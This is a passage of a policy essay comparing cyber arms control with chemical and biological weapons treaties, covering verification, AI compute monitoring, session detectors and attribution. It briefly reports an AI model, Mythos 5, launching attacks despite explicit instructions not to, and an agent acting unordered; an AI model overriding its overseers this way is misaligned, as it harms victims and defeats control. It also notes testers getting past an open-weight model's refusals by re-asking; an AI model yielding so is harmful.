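| Inspection that does no damage | A tank is still full after inspectors measure it | Someone may patch a flaw soon after an inspector sees it |

### Quantities and plants

When chemical inspectors draw up a mass balance, they rely on matter being conserved, so a missing tonne must have gone somewhere. But a programmer can copy an exploit to a hundred laptops in a minute and the original stays where it was, so nothing goes missing. An inspector who finds three copies can't tell how many others exist.

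Reinhold and Reuter (2024), in *Arms Control and Its Applicability to Cyberspace*, conclude for similar reasons that measures to limit or reduce the number of weapons will not work in cyberspace. They add that governments have no agreed way to measure how much damage a cyber tool could do. Each government therefore tends to assume the worst about the others and prepare for it, sometimes by building its own offensive tools.

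Facilities that make cyber weapons are just as hard to identify. A factory that makes nerve agent needs special vessels, air filters and a supply of antidotes. A unit that writes exploits needs desks, computers and an internet connection, which ordinary offices also have. Inspectors who found the right building might still misread the work inside it. *Cyber arms control*, an online teaching unit, points out that a country has to know an attacker's systems in advance to be able to hit back. Staff preparing to retaliate would therefore search foreign networks for weak points, just as an aggressor's staff would.

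### Traces and speed

A government can't easily remove every chemical breakdown product from a factory's soil and drains, even if it scrubs the floor. Computers leave traces too, and inspectors can often recover deleted files, but the party under inspection controls the record. Its staff can alter logs, or they can encrypt a disk from the start and destroy the key when they hear that inspectors are coming, which makes the recovered files unreadable. A recovered file is also weak proof of its origin, because even if two laboratories agree on what a program does, they can't tell from the program alone which machine it came from or who put it there.

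Software also changes quickly. According to *Cyber arms control*, checking complex software, including updates, without too much intrusion is an unsolved problem. An inspector who approves an AI agent can't vouch for it after the next update. Engineers can also convert a chemical plant, but they need new equipment and time to install it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention uses this slowness when it limits the size of the vessels at a country's main Schedule 1 facility. A cyber treaty would have no such protection. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours on its fastest run through the hardest British test network. A country that had no exploits on the day of an inspection might have some by the end of the week, so even an honest and complete inspection would soon be out of date.

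### Destruction and disclosure

After the plant in Kentucky destroyed the last declared chemical rocket, it could not be reassembled. But if a government deleted 40 exploits in front of inspectors, they would only see 40 files disappear from one machine. Other copies might be on a backup, on a memory stick or with a contractor, and the people who wrote the exploits would remember how they worked. To prove that the exploits were gone, the government would have to show that no copy existed anywhere, which no inspection can do.

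Cyber disarmament does have one lasting form of destruction. If a government tells the manufacturer about a flaw and the manufacturer fixes it, every exploit that depends on the flaw stops working against updated systems, including any hidden copies. Chemical disarmament has nothing as effective, because burning one rocket does nothing to another in a secret depot.

Disclosing a flaw can also arm attackers until the fix reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Firefox's developers had published some security fixes but had not yet shipped them to users. The model worked backwards from the fixes and built working exploits for six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. The victim had to click only once. A treaty body that collected undisclosed flaws from dozens of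 governments would have to guard them extremely well, or thieves could get more exploits from it than from any single government.

Inspectors can count every shell at a chemical depot without making any of them less deadly, but inspecting an exploit has the same side effect as disclosure because it reveals the flaw behind it. If an intelligence agency explained a router flaw to inspectors from five countries, any of those countries could protect its own routers that night and attack someone else's before the manufacturer released a patch.

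The draft article in the previous section lets governments keep exploits for espionage and lawful war. To prove its compliance, a member would have to sacrifice exploits it is allowed to have, and most would refuse. A total ban on exploits would not have this problem, since its purpose would be to eliminate them.

Managed access solves a similar problem in chemistry, but an equivalent for exploits is hard to design. A government could deposit a cryptographic hash of each exploit, as Anthropic did with its unpatched flaws, and prove later that it had held them at the time. Inspectors still couldn't tell from the hashes whether an exploit worked against waterworks or whether the government had left some exploits out.

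Reinhold and Reuter still see some room for verification. They favour judging software by technical features that can be measured before it is used. They object to definitions based on an attack's target, purpose and intended damage, because these can be applied only afterwards. The general-purpose criterion could have the same problem. It formally covers preparations for an attack, but it applies too late if the attack itself is the only evidence of purpose.

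### What AI adds back

Frontier AI depends on hardware, which is much more like chemicals than software is. Developers need specialised chips, data centres to house them, and a great deal of electricity. A chip can be in only one place at a time, so it makes sense to count chips, as inspectors count chemical stocks.

Researchers have already begun counting AI chips without a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) uses Epoch AI's estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Epoch AI knows much less about where the chips are, since its catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. OPCW inspectors would not accept a mass balance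 with a gap that large, but it is a far better starting point than anyone has for exploits.

New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all advanced chips. Three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could in principle track each chip from the factory to a data centre. The system could cover most of the world's computing capacity with only a few countries taking part. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the computing capacity delivered since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

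Large undeclared data centres are easier to find by satellite than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a computer program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and missed all four that were smaller. Cooling equipment explains much of the difference. At 10 megawatts, a fairly small building has a row of large cooling towers, which looks odd. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooler as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single public study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

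Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a government could make a data centre harder to find by building it underground or pumping its heat into a large body of water. It could also put the data centre inside a power station, where outsiders can't easily separate its electricity use from everything else.

Hardware therefore has most of the properties in the table's left-hand column. Inspectors can count chips without damaging them, and crushing a chip destroys it permanently. But the trained model that runs on the chips is a file, which people can copy and hide, just as they can an exploit.

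### Proposals for checking AI computing

Researchers have proposed several ways to monitor this hardware, mostly to check limits on training powerful models. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) say that inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Most other methods in their survey need years of research first. Scher and Thiergart doubt that outsiders could work out what chips are doing from power use alone if a well-funded government wanted to mislead them.

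One favored method is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to one another but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when thousands of them train one model together. This might work well against secret training, but it would do little against hacking, because an agent that attacks a network mostly reads and writes text.

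*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) offers a fuller scheme with six layers of checks. It begins with a declaration, as chemical verification does. Suppose a government declares that a data centre with 10,000 chips spent March training a translation model. Inspectors could check this claim with security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure things like electricity use. They could also rerun part of the declared training on computers that both sides trust, and do the computing equivalent of a mass balance by checking whether all the declared work adds up to the amount of computing estimated from the sensor readings. The other three layers depend on people, through whistleblowing, staff interviews and the work of intelligence agencies.

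Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but engineers haven't built or tested many of the devices. They expect a determined government could evade the three technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The human layers need less preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew about the cheating and how loyal those people were.

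The scheme covers only large-scale computing, which Baker and colleagues define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months. They acknowledge that a frontier model might be dangerous even when run on a small scale, and hacking is a good example. The low end of their range might be 2,000 chips for 60 days, or 2.88 million chip-hours, which would cost about $5.8 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run through the British test network used $168 of computing, so the same money would pay for roughly 34,000 runs. A single run would use less electricity than the margin of error of the data centre's meter. Baker and colleagues think the chip features and data recorders might still catch small uses, because they capture everything the chips do, but that the sensors and human layers probably would not.

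*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case with a small "guarantee processor", which could report what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. Rival countries wouldn't have to trust the same manufacturer, because each could supply its own processor, and the device would lock if the two processors gave conflicting results.

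Inspectors would also have to check the devices themselves. Aarne and Petrie suggest thorough tests on a random sample of perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheating government gets 1,000 doctored devices into production, the chance that the sample includes at least one is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63 percent. The chance is about 10 percent for 100 doctored devices and 0.1 percent for one. Sampling therefore protects fairly well against a secret government training cluster, which takes many chips, but poorly against theft of a finished model, for which Aarne and Petrie warn that a thief may need to compromise only one device. They also accept that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered computing.

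None of this equipment is ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found that the ones most useful for treaties were the least mature. It cites an estimate that chip makers would need 18 months to four years to develop chips that securely count their own operations, and another four years to get enough of them into use. Scher and Thiergart were more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor. They thought engineers could design and test it in under two years and then add it to existing chips.

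*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) investigates whether the electric current flowing into an Nvidia H200 chip can confirm what the owner says the chip is doing. Work like this is still at the laboratory stage.

### How much computing, and what for?

All these methods are better at measuring computing than at revealing its purpose. For example, two data centres might each run the same hacking agent on 100 chips overnight, one to test a hospital's network at the hospital's request and the other to break into a hospital abroad. Their chips and electricity use could be identical.

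Software that classifies computing work doesn't solve this. Ansari reports that some classifiers recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten model designs, although nobody has systematically tested them against people trying to fool them. Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only separate training from other work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the data that enters and leaves a group of AI chips. The paper treats these recordings as raw evidence and leaves it to a later step to determine whether the work broke any rule.

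If a cyber treaty limited computing, its members could verify the number of chips fairly well, but they would learn little from that number about whether anyone plans to attack a power grid. Finke (2026) describes a similar trade-off in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, which considers when NATO members and China should relax a hypothetical cap on the computing used to train a model. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for going further, and observes that conditions which are easy to verify tend to be less accurate measures of risk. Finke also points out that models would go on improving under the cap because of better training data and methods. The cap therefore wouldn't keep hacking ability constant.

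Scher and Thiergart mention the more direct approach of building models that refuse to violate international agreements. They think this is probably feasible for the systems of 2024 after a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for more capable ones. Mythos 5 gives some reason for doubt, because it sometimes attacked even after researchers had told it, in capital letters, not to. A government that controlled its own copy of a model could also train the refusals away.

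### Usage records as evidence of purpose

Companies that run AI models for customers probably hold the best evidence of purpose. Cloud providers already record how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much network traffic, for billing. Ansari rates these records as usable today, but they mostly show amounts rather than purpose. Identity checks can add the customer's name and stated purpose, although a customer refused by one provider can split the work among several others.

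The company that runs the model can see much more, including the user's instructions, the agent's commands and the systems it contacts. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude sorted stolen data by its value to an intelligence service, which a security test doesn't require. An inspector looking at a full chlorine tank has no comparable evidence of how the owner plans to use it.

If an agent starts probing 40 addresses belonging to a power company, the AI provider can check whether the company agreed to a test and then look at what the agent does next. An honest tester reports the weak points to the company. If the agent installs hidden programs and reports nothing, the claim of testing is hard to believe. This is close to the types-and-quantities test, except that the provider judges the agent's actions rather than tonnes of chemicals.

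Attackers can defeat this by splitting an operation among many accounts or companies, so that no provider sees enough of it to understand it. A government can also order a company on its territory to withhold or falsify records. Foreign inspectors couldn't read everything, because a security firm's sessions may describe every unpatched flaw in a bank. Managed access could help with that last problem. Inspectors might ask a provider whether any session contacted a particular waterworks during the week of an attack, and see only the matching records.

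### A million security sessions

No company has enough staff to read every session, so software would have to choose which ones people look at. Even a good detector produces far more false alarms than real ones when attacks are rare. In an invented example, a provider handles a million security sessions, of which 0.1 percent are hostile. Its detector catches 95 percent of the hostile sessions and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

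| | Hostile | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flagged | 950 | 19,980 | 20,930 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 979,020 | 979,070 |

Only 950 of the 20,930 alarms, or about 4.5 percent, are correct. The other 19,980 flag legitimate customers.

Catching more attackers would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the detector found all 1,000 hostile sessions, only 4.8 percent of its alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms would help much more. For half of the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only 950 legitimate sessions, fewer than one in a thousand. That would be hard to achieve because honest testers and attackers use the same commands.

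A second check helps if it uses different evidence. If the provider followed up each alarm by checking for the owner's permission, with the same error rates as the detector, about 900 hostile sessions and 400 legitimate ones would remain flagged, so nearly 70 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. This holds only if the two checks' errors are independent. A second program that analyzed the same commands would probably flag the same honest testers.

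Alarms are also more reliable when monitoring is limited to systems that few people have an innocent reason to access. Suppose that 10 percent of 1,000 sessions that touch the controls of foreign power grids are hostile. The original detector would raise 95 correct alarms and 18 false ones, so 84 percent of its alarms would be correct. This is another argument for protecting a short list of such systems, as the draft article does.

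The acceptable error rate depends on what happens after an alarm. A company can tolerate many false alarms if each leads only to a phone call, but a government can't accuse another of breaking a treaty on evidence that is wrong 95 percent of the time. The OPCW sends a sample to at least two laboratories partly for this reason. An automatic flag in an AI company's records would need at least as much confirmation before anyone treated it as a violation.

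### Secret state systems

Usage records are useless if the suspected government runs its own model. Its military can keep the model on a closed network, and its staff will decide what to record and delete. Baker and colleagues point out that checks on public AI products wouldn't reveal private uses such as cyberattacks. National Authorities have a similar weakness under the chemical treaty.

Inspectors would then have to find the hardware, and a government trying to hide it has a good chance of succeeding. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a concealed site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or the equivalent. A hacking unit needs far fewer chips. The container with 100 chips couldn't train a frontier model in any reasonable time, but it could probably run a finished one for a small team.

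The government may not need to hide a military data centre. It could declare the site, let inspectors count the chips, and refuse to say what the chips are used for. That refusal is easy to defend if the treaty permits espionage and preparation for lawful war. Whistleblowers and foreign spies might still reveal the truth, as they sometimes do with weapons programmes. But Baker and colleagues doubt that personnel checks would work reliably on small deployments, because so few people need to know about them.

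### Open-weight models

People outside government can also avoid the records by running an open-weight model, which its developer can neither monitor nor take back. The remaining safeguards are weak. When the AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got round this by asking again.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, did about as well on short hacking tasks as a closed model from February. On simulated networks, it matched one from the previous November. A long run on a test network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 with the closed models.

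*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's estimate that GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its index of cyber ability, scored about as well as the best closed models had 6 to 7 months earlier. The two estimates come from different tests and different models, so the slightly longer lag in October doesn't show that the gap has grown.

If the lag stays at 6 to 7 months, anyone with suitable hardware could run a model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra by around mid-2027. It may not, because AISI warned that its results didn't predict whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that closed models made in April 2026. Even so, if a treaty relied on companies' usage records, those records would cover the most capable models for only months before open-weight models matched them.

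Defenders can use that time to find and fix flaws before attackers have the same tools. Governments could also try to lengthen it by stopping their companies from publishing the weights of the strongest models. That would work only for models not yet published, because people already have the others on their own machines.

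## What is a purpose-based ban worth without inspection?

If governments can hide their hacking units from inspectors, a cyber treaty would have to work largely without inspection. Two older treaties that had no inspectors suggest how that might turn out. Governments broke both the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which banned the use of gas and germs in war, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which banned keeping germs for hostile purposes.

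### A promise with conditions

Members of the Geneva Protocol agreed to be bound "as between themselves". In a chapter of *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* (Lele, 2025), Zanders explains that these words made the Protocol a contract, so if one army used gas, its enemy could lawfully reply with gas. The Protocol didn't protect countries that had not joined, colonies or rebel groups, because they weren't parties to it. Most members have since withdrawn the reservations that spelled out these limits, to avoid contradicting later treaties.

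The Geneva Protocol didn't limit stockpiles, so governments could keep chemical weapons ready for retaliation, and fear of retaliation was the main means of enforcing the ban. By the 1970s and 1980s, an estimated 25 states were developing chemical weapons, according to *Chemical Weapons*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA).

A cyber treaty on the same terms would have a large gap, because governments often work through outsiders. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites a growing consensus that activist hackers and "cyber militias" mostly operate alongside governments or on their instructions. If a gang shut down a hospital with a government's quiet approval, that government could say it had kept its promise.

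### Why armies held back in the Second World War

The Nazis murdered people with gas in concentration camps, and Japan used gas in China, but no army used it on Europe's battlefields. Price and Tannenwald, in *Norms and Deterrence*, report that historians largely agree on three reasons why armies didn't use it there. Each side feared retaliation, governments and the public found gas abhorrent (a view the Protocol reinforced), and armies weren't ready to use it.

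Winston Churchill's behaviour supports the first explanation. In May 1942 he threatened on the radio to gas German cities if Germany used gas against the Soviet Union. In private he called it "absurd to consider morality on this topic". The National Interest's *Lessons From the Deadliest Chemical War (That Never Happenned)* concludes that practical deterrence kept British and German gas in storage.

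Price and Tannenwald reply that deterrence can't explain the war in the Pacific. Gas would have been very effective against Japanese soldiers in caves and tunnels, and the United States had no gas attack to fear in return, but it didn't use any. They argue that governments feared gas more than firebombing, which those governments carried out on a huge scale, because decades of condemnation had set gas apart. In their view, this also helps explain why armies never trained with gas as an ordinary weapon.

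The Pacific case is good evidence that fear of retaliation was not the only reason armies held back from using gas, although nobody can separate the Protocol's effect from that of the disgust that produced it. The comparison is discouraging for cyber. Churchill's threat was believable because a city under gas attack in 1942 would have known who sent the bombers, but hackers can hide where they come from. Armies are also much better prepared to launch cyberattacks than they were to use gas. A newspaper survey that Eilstrup-Sangiovanni cites found that by 2015 at least 29 governments had offensive cyber units and more than 60 countries were developing cyber weapons.

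### Iraq's gas attacks on Iran

Iraq invaded Iran in September 1980. Iranian accounts date the first gas attacks to January 1981, according to The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War*, and the attacks escalated in the second half of 1983. In March 1984 the UN Secretary-General sent the first of several teams of specialists to investigate, and they confirmed that someone was using chemical weapons.

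The Security Council responded weakly to Iraq's chemical attacks on Iran. *Iraq once devastated Iran with chemical weapons as the world stood by* (Asadzade, 2024) describes statements in 1984 and 1985 that condemned the attacks but urged "both parties" to respect the laws of war. The Council first named Iraqi forces in March 1986, in a declaration, which has less legal weight than a resolution. None of its resolutions from 1986 to 1988 named Iraq as responsible.

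Meanwhile the attacks got worse. In June 1987 Iraqi aircraft gassed the Iranian town of Sardasht, killing 130 people and injuring 8,000. In March 1988 Iraq gassed Halabja, one of its own Kurdish towns, killing about 5,000. Many Western governments saw Iraq as a barrier to revolutionary Iran, and the United States gave Iraq intelligence on Iranian troops even though it knew about the gas. Asadzade thinks this passivity probably emboldened Saddam Hussein. By 1986 the Council had a clear rule, an independent investigation and a named culprit, so better inspection would not have solved its problem.

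Gas also helped Iraq win battles. Iraqi forces used it when they recaptured the al-Faw peninsula in 36 hours in 1988. When Ayatollah Khomeini explained why he had accepted a ceasefire, he cited Iraq's chemical weapons and Iran's inability to counter them. This counts against the theory that governments gave up chemical weapons mostly because they weren't very useful, a theory Brown and Friedman apply to cyber.

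Iran admitted in 1998 that it had possessed chemical weapons late in the war, so it hadn't relied on the Protocol alone. NTI's *Iran Chemical Overview* finds too little evidence to conclude that Iran used them.

### The biological ban and the Soviet Union

The Biological Weapons Convention bans germs that no peaceful purpose justifies, much as the chemical treaty does with poisons. Its negotiators considered inspection but gave up on it. In Lele's collection, James Revill of the UN's disarmament research institute quotes a British ambassador who said in 1968 that effective verification was "beyond the wit of man". The same equipment can grow vaccines or weapons, and a small stock of germs can quickly become a large one. Inspectors would have needed access to defence laboratories and company secrets. The United States also doubted that biological weapons were much use to powerful countries,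 which made the risk of cheating easier to accept.

A member that suspects another of a violation can ask for consultations or complain to the Security Council. Complaining to the Council was nearly useless in the Soviet case because the Soviet Union could veto any action.

The Soviet Union went on developing biological weapons after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975. Perry Robinson (1998) says in *The CWC Verification Regime* that the country built large-scale production capacity inside its civilian drug and biotechnology industry. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, many of them at Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian work. From outside, a factory that could make anthrax looked like one that made vaccines.

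The first strong hint of the programme came from an accident in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The United States raised the incident in 1980, but Soviet officials blamed infected meat. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the programme's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted the programme in 1992, seventeen years after the treaty took effect.

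In another case the accusers were probably wrong. The United States alleged that Soviet allies had attacked people in Southeast Asia with a toxin that survivors called "yellow rain". Matthew Meselson and other scientists argued that the yellow spots were bee droppings, and most specialists came to agree. Members had no inspectors to send in either case, so both the true accusation and the doubtful one remained unresolved for years.

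Cyber programmes have leaked too. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the US National Security Agency, and North Korea soon used one of the exploits in WannaCry, an attack that disrupted British hospitals. But a leak like this would be weak evidence of a treaty violation, because the agency could say it kept the exploit for espionage.

### Thirty-five years of trying to add verification

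Members of the biological treaty began seriously examining verification in 1991. A group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures and concluded that some would help. Negotiators then spent years on a legally binding protocol with declarations and visits, partly modelled on the chemical treaty. By 2001 the chairman had produced a 210-page compromise text. That July the United States rejected the whole approach and the talks collapsed. Revill adds that the American rejection concealed many other countries' objections.

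Verification stayed off the formal agenda for two decades. The United States softened its position in 2021, and a conference in 2022 set up a working group to discuss the subject again. Many of the old disagreements returned. Russia favours lists of dangerous germs, while other members worry that lists would go out of date. Limits on quantity are even harder to use than in chemistry, because a sample can grow past them within hours. One gram of bacteria that doubles every 30 minutes, for example, becomes about a kilogram in five hours if it has enough food.

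By the end of the August 2026 session, members had fully or provisionally agreed 93.5 percent of the Biological Weapons Convention working group's draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But much of the text on verification only sets out what later discussions might cover, so even complete agreement on the report would not lead to inspections by itself. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention* lists the group's last five working days as 7–11 December 2026.

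In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to build an AI system for verifying the Biological Weapons Convention. Such a system could compare research papers, equipment orders and satellite images to find laboratories whose work doesn't match their claims. But it would still have to infer what happens inside a closed building from evidence that a government can manipulate, and a mistake could be serious. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and soil samples seemed to show that it was being used for weapons work.

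That example comes from *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (Lewis, 2026), a sceptical article for an American think tank. James Lewis argues that governments reach agreements like this only when they share a fear and agree to act on it, as Washington and Moscow did after the Cuban missile crisis. He sees no such consensus on AI. He thinks China might join talks mainly to slow the United States down, and that each extra participant makes a deal harder to reach.

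Lewis is less worried about biological weapons themselves, because they are unpredictable and can infect the attacker. AI makes them easier to design but doesn't remove either problem. The same reasoning doesn't apply to cyberattacks, which are easier to aim and which governments already carry out. But his political argument applies to any new treaty, including one on cyberattacks, however well it is drafted.

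### Investigating after an attack

Investigators who start from an attack don't have to search a whole country for hidden weapons. The UN has had a procedure for such investigations since 1987. As UNODA's *Secretary-General’s Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons* explains, any UN member can report a suspected chemical or biological attack, and the Secretary-General can then send a team. The UN draws on lists of experts and laboratories that governments have nominated, rather than keeping a permanent staff of investigators.

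The Secretary-General doesn't need the Security Council's approval to open an investigation, so no country can veto one. But *Investigation of Alleged Use of Biological Weapons* (Jakob, Kloth and Mergler, 2024) points out that the team can't enter a country that refuses to cooperate. The UN has used the current procedure in Mozambique and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, according to UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations*. The OPCW now handles most chemical cases, and nobody has yet used the UN procedure for a biological case.

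A biological team would first have to decide whether an attack had happened. Jakob and colleagues list some clues, such as a disease that appears in an unusual season, place or age group. Cyber investigators have the same problem, because an accident can be as disruptive as a major attack. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights around the world.

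Syria shows what an investigation can establish when the suspect controls the territory. In 2013 the UN team confirmed that someone had fired rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin at suburbs of Damascus, but its mandate did not let it say who. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention that autumn under threat of American air strikes. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the outcry had strengthened the norm against chemical weapons, and noted that both sides in the war denied using them. He was right that no one defended the attack, but the chlorine attacks that began in 2014 suggest that a government can secretly break a norm it publicly accepts.

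The OPCW then divided the work between two teams. Its Fact-Finding Mission establishes whether someone used a chemical as a weapon. Global Issues' *Syria* (2022) reports that the mission had "reasonable grounds" to believe someone used a chlorine cylinder as a weapon in Kafr Zeita in October 2016. In another case, the mission found that someone had used a blistering agent in September 2015 but couldn't establish whether it was used as a weapon. The second team tries to identify the attackers when the mission has confirmed a chemical attack or thinks one likely.

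Governments disagreed over that second task. In August 2015 a Security Council resolution, listed in Al-Bab's *Syria and chemical weapons*, set up a joint UN–OPCW body to identify the perpetrators. The body blamed the Syrian government for several attacks and the Islamic State group for others. Russia vetoed its renewal in November 2017. In June 2018 members of the OPCW, where Russia had no veto, voted to give the job to the organisation's own staff.

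In April 2021 the new team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib in February 2018. The OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation later that month, more than three years after the attack. Global Issues' *Accountability crucial to ‘truly relegate’ Syria chemical weapons to history* (2021) reports that in June Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that the world would keep sending a message of impunity until it held those responsible to account.

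### Who carried out a cyberattack?

Cyber investigators would have one advantage over the teams in Syria, because a country hacked by another holds much of the evidence and can invite them in. They could copy the damaged computers' drives, read the logs and collect the attacker's programs. But the trail usually leads to rented or hijacked machines in other countries, whose governments may not help.

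AI makes some of the usual clues less useful and adds a new one.

| Clue | How an attacker can mislead investigators | What AI agents change |
|---|---|---|
| Servers and internet addresses | Use machines in other countries | Agents can switch machines faster |
| Code and habits | Copy another group's tools | Models can imitate many styles, and rival groups may use the same model |
| Working hours and language | Work at night and plant foreign words | Agents work at any hour and in most languages |
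| Targets and stolen data | Attack extra targets as cover | Little, because the choice still reflects someone's interests |
| Spies and intercepted messages | Keep the group small | There are fewer people to recruit or overhear |
| The AI company's records | Open accounts under false names, or run an open-weight model | This evidence didn't exist before |

Governments have become fairly confident about naming attackers in public. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry seven months after the attack. In February 2018, Britain and the United States blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a destructive program that had spread from Ukraine the previous June. Formal accusations in the best-known cases have generally held up as more evidence came out. But governments keep much of their evidence secret and choose which cases to announce, so nobody can work out how often they are wrong.

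Attackers also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that seemed to point to North Korean hackers. Researchers found that someone had forged part of it, and American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack.

AI could make such forgeries common. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that Group A or someone else carried out an attack, and then finds Group A's distinctive code. If Group A leaves that code in 80 percent of its attacks and others leave it in 2 percent of theirs, the chance that Group A is responsible rises to about 98 percent. If easier imitation raises that 2 percent to 40 percent, the chance is only about 67 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how a clue can become much weaker evidence even though the real group hasn't changed its habits.

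The AI company's records might make up for this loss, as Anthropic's did in the 2025 espionage campaign, but not if a government runs its own model.

Even a perfect trace may lead only to an AI agent. In the Mythos 5 incident of July 2026, an outside investigator who traced the malicious code would have arrived at a British government institute. The investigator would have identified the right computers but misunderstood what happened if they assumed that someone had ordered the agent to act. Under paragraph 6 of the draft article, the investigator would only need to show whose agent it was and that the owner failed to take reasonable care.

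### An independent body to name attackers

Like Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, others have wanted a joint body to investigate cyberattacks. In 2017 Microsoft called for an independent organisation that would examine attacks and publish evidence about the governments behind them. The same year, researchers at RAND, an American research institute, proposed a consortium of technical and policy experts without formal government representatives.

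Leaving governments out of the body would make it harder for a suspect to block a report, as Russia did in the Security Council. But the body would lose some of the best evidence, because intelligence services rarely share intercepted messages with outsiders. Companies might help, although many of them sell to one government and are afraid of another.

The OPCW's two-laboratory rule suggests a partial solution. The body could give copies of the same disks and logs to teams in different countries, have them work separately, and publish what they agreed on. Like the OPCW, it could also establish what happened before trying to establish who did it. Victims would then at least get an independent account of the damage, even if nobody could name the attacker. Secret intelligence would remain a problem, because two teams that rely on the same agency's tip haven't independently confirmed each other's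 findings.

### Putting people on trial

The treaties discussed so far mainly bind governments. Meselson and Robinson's draft convention, which they developed in the Harvard Sussex Program from 1996, would let courts punish individuals by making work on chemical and biological weapons an international crime, like piracy or aircraft hijacking. Each member would have to investigate any suspect who might be on its territory, whatever the suspect's nationality and wherever the crime took place. If the facts justified it, the member would have to prosecute the suspect or send them to a country that would.

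The chemical treaty doesn't go this far, so a foreign scientist who made nerve agent at home can visit another member country without fear of arrest under it. Neither an official position nor a superior's orders would be a defence under the draft. Britain relied on a similar rule in the treaty against torture when Spain asked it to extradite Augusto Pinochet, Chile's former president.

The Netherlands presented the draft to a European Union legal group in January 2002, and the British government said that year that it would be ready to see the idea go forward. Governments have still not adopted the draft. The International Criminal Court's founding treaty makes the use of gas a war crime, and a later amendment added biological weapons. But Meselson Archive's *International Criminal Law* says that no international law makes individuals liable for everything the two weapons treaties prohibit.

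A cyber version would close the gap that the Budapest Convention leaves for government hackers. An officer who had blacked out a city on orders could no longer use those orders as a defense in court. Russia doesn't extradite its citizens, so a Russian officer would be safe at home but would risk arrest on a holiday in Greece. Programmers who wanted a career abroad might turn down that kind of work.

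Governments with large hacking units would see the same risk to their own staff. An American officer could be arrested in a country friendly to China over an exploit that the US government says is for espionage. A criminal conviction would require much stronger evidence of purpose than a diplomatic protest, and most of that evidence would be secret. The approach would work best against people who attack hospitals or power grids, because the damage itself is strong evidence of purpose.

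### Could an unenforceable ban make things worse?

The usual objection is that a ban without inspection binds only honest governments. A democracy with independent courts and an investigative press would probably have to dismantle a forbidden programme, while a secretive rival could keep its own. The treaty might even help the rival, just as the Soviet Union could point to its membership of the Biological Weapons Convention while it built weapons plants. Governments that trusted the treaty could also neglect their defences.

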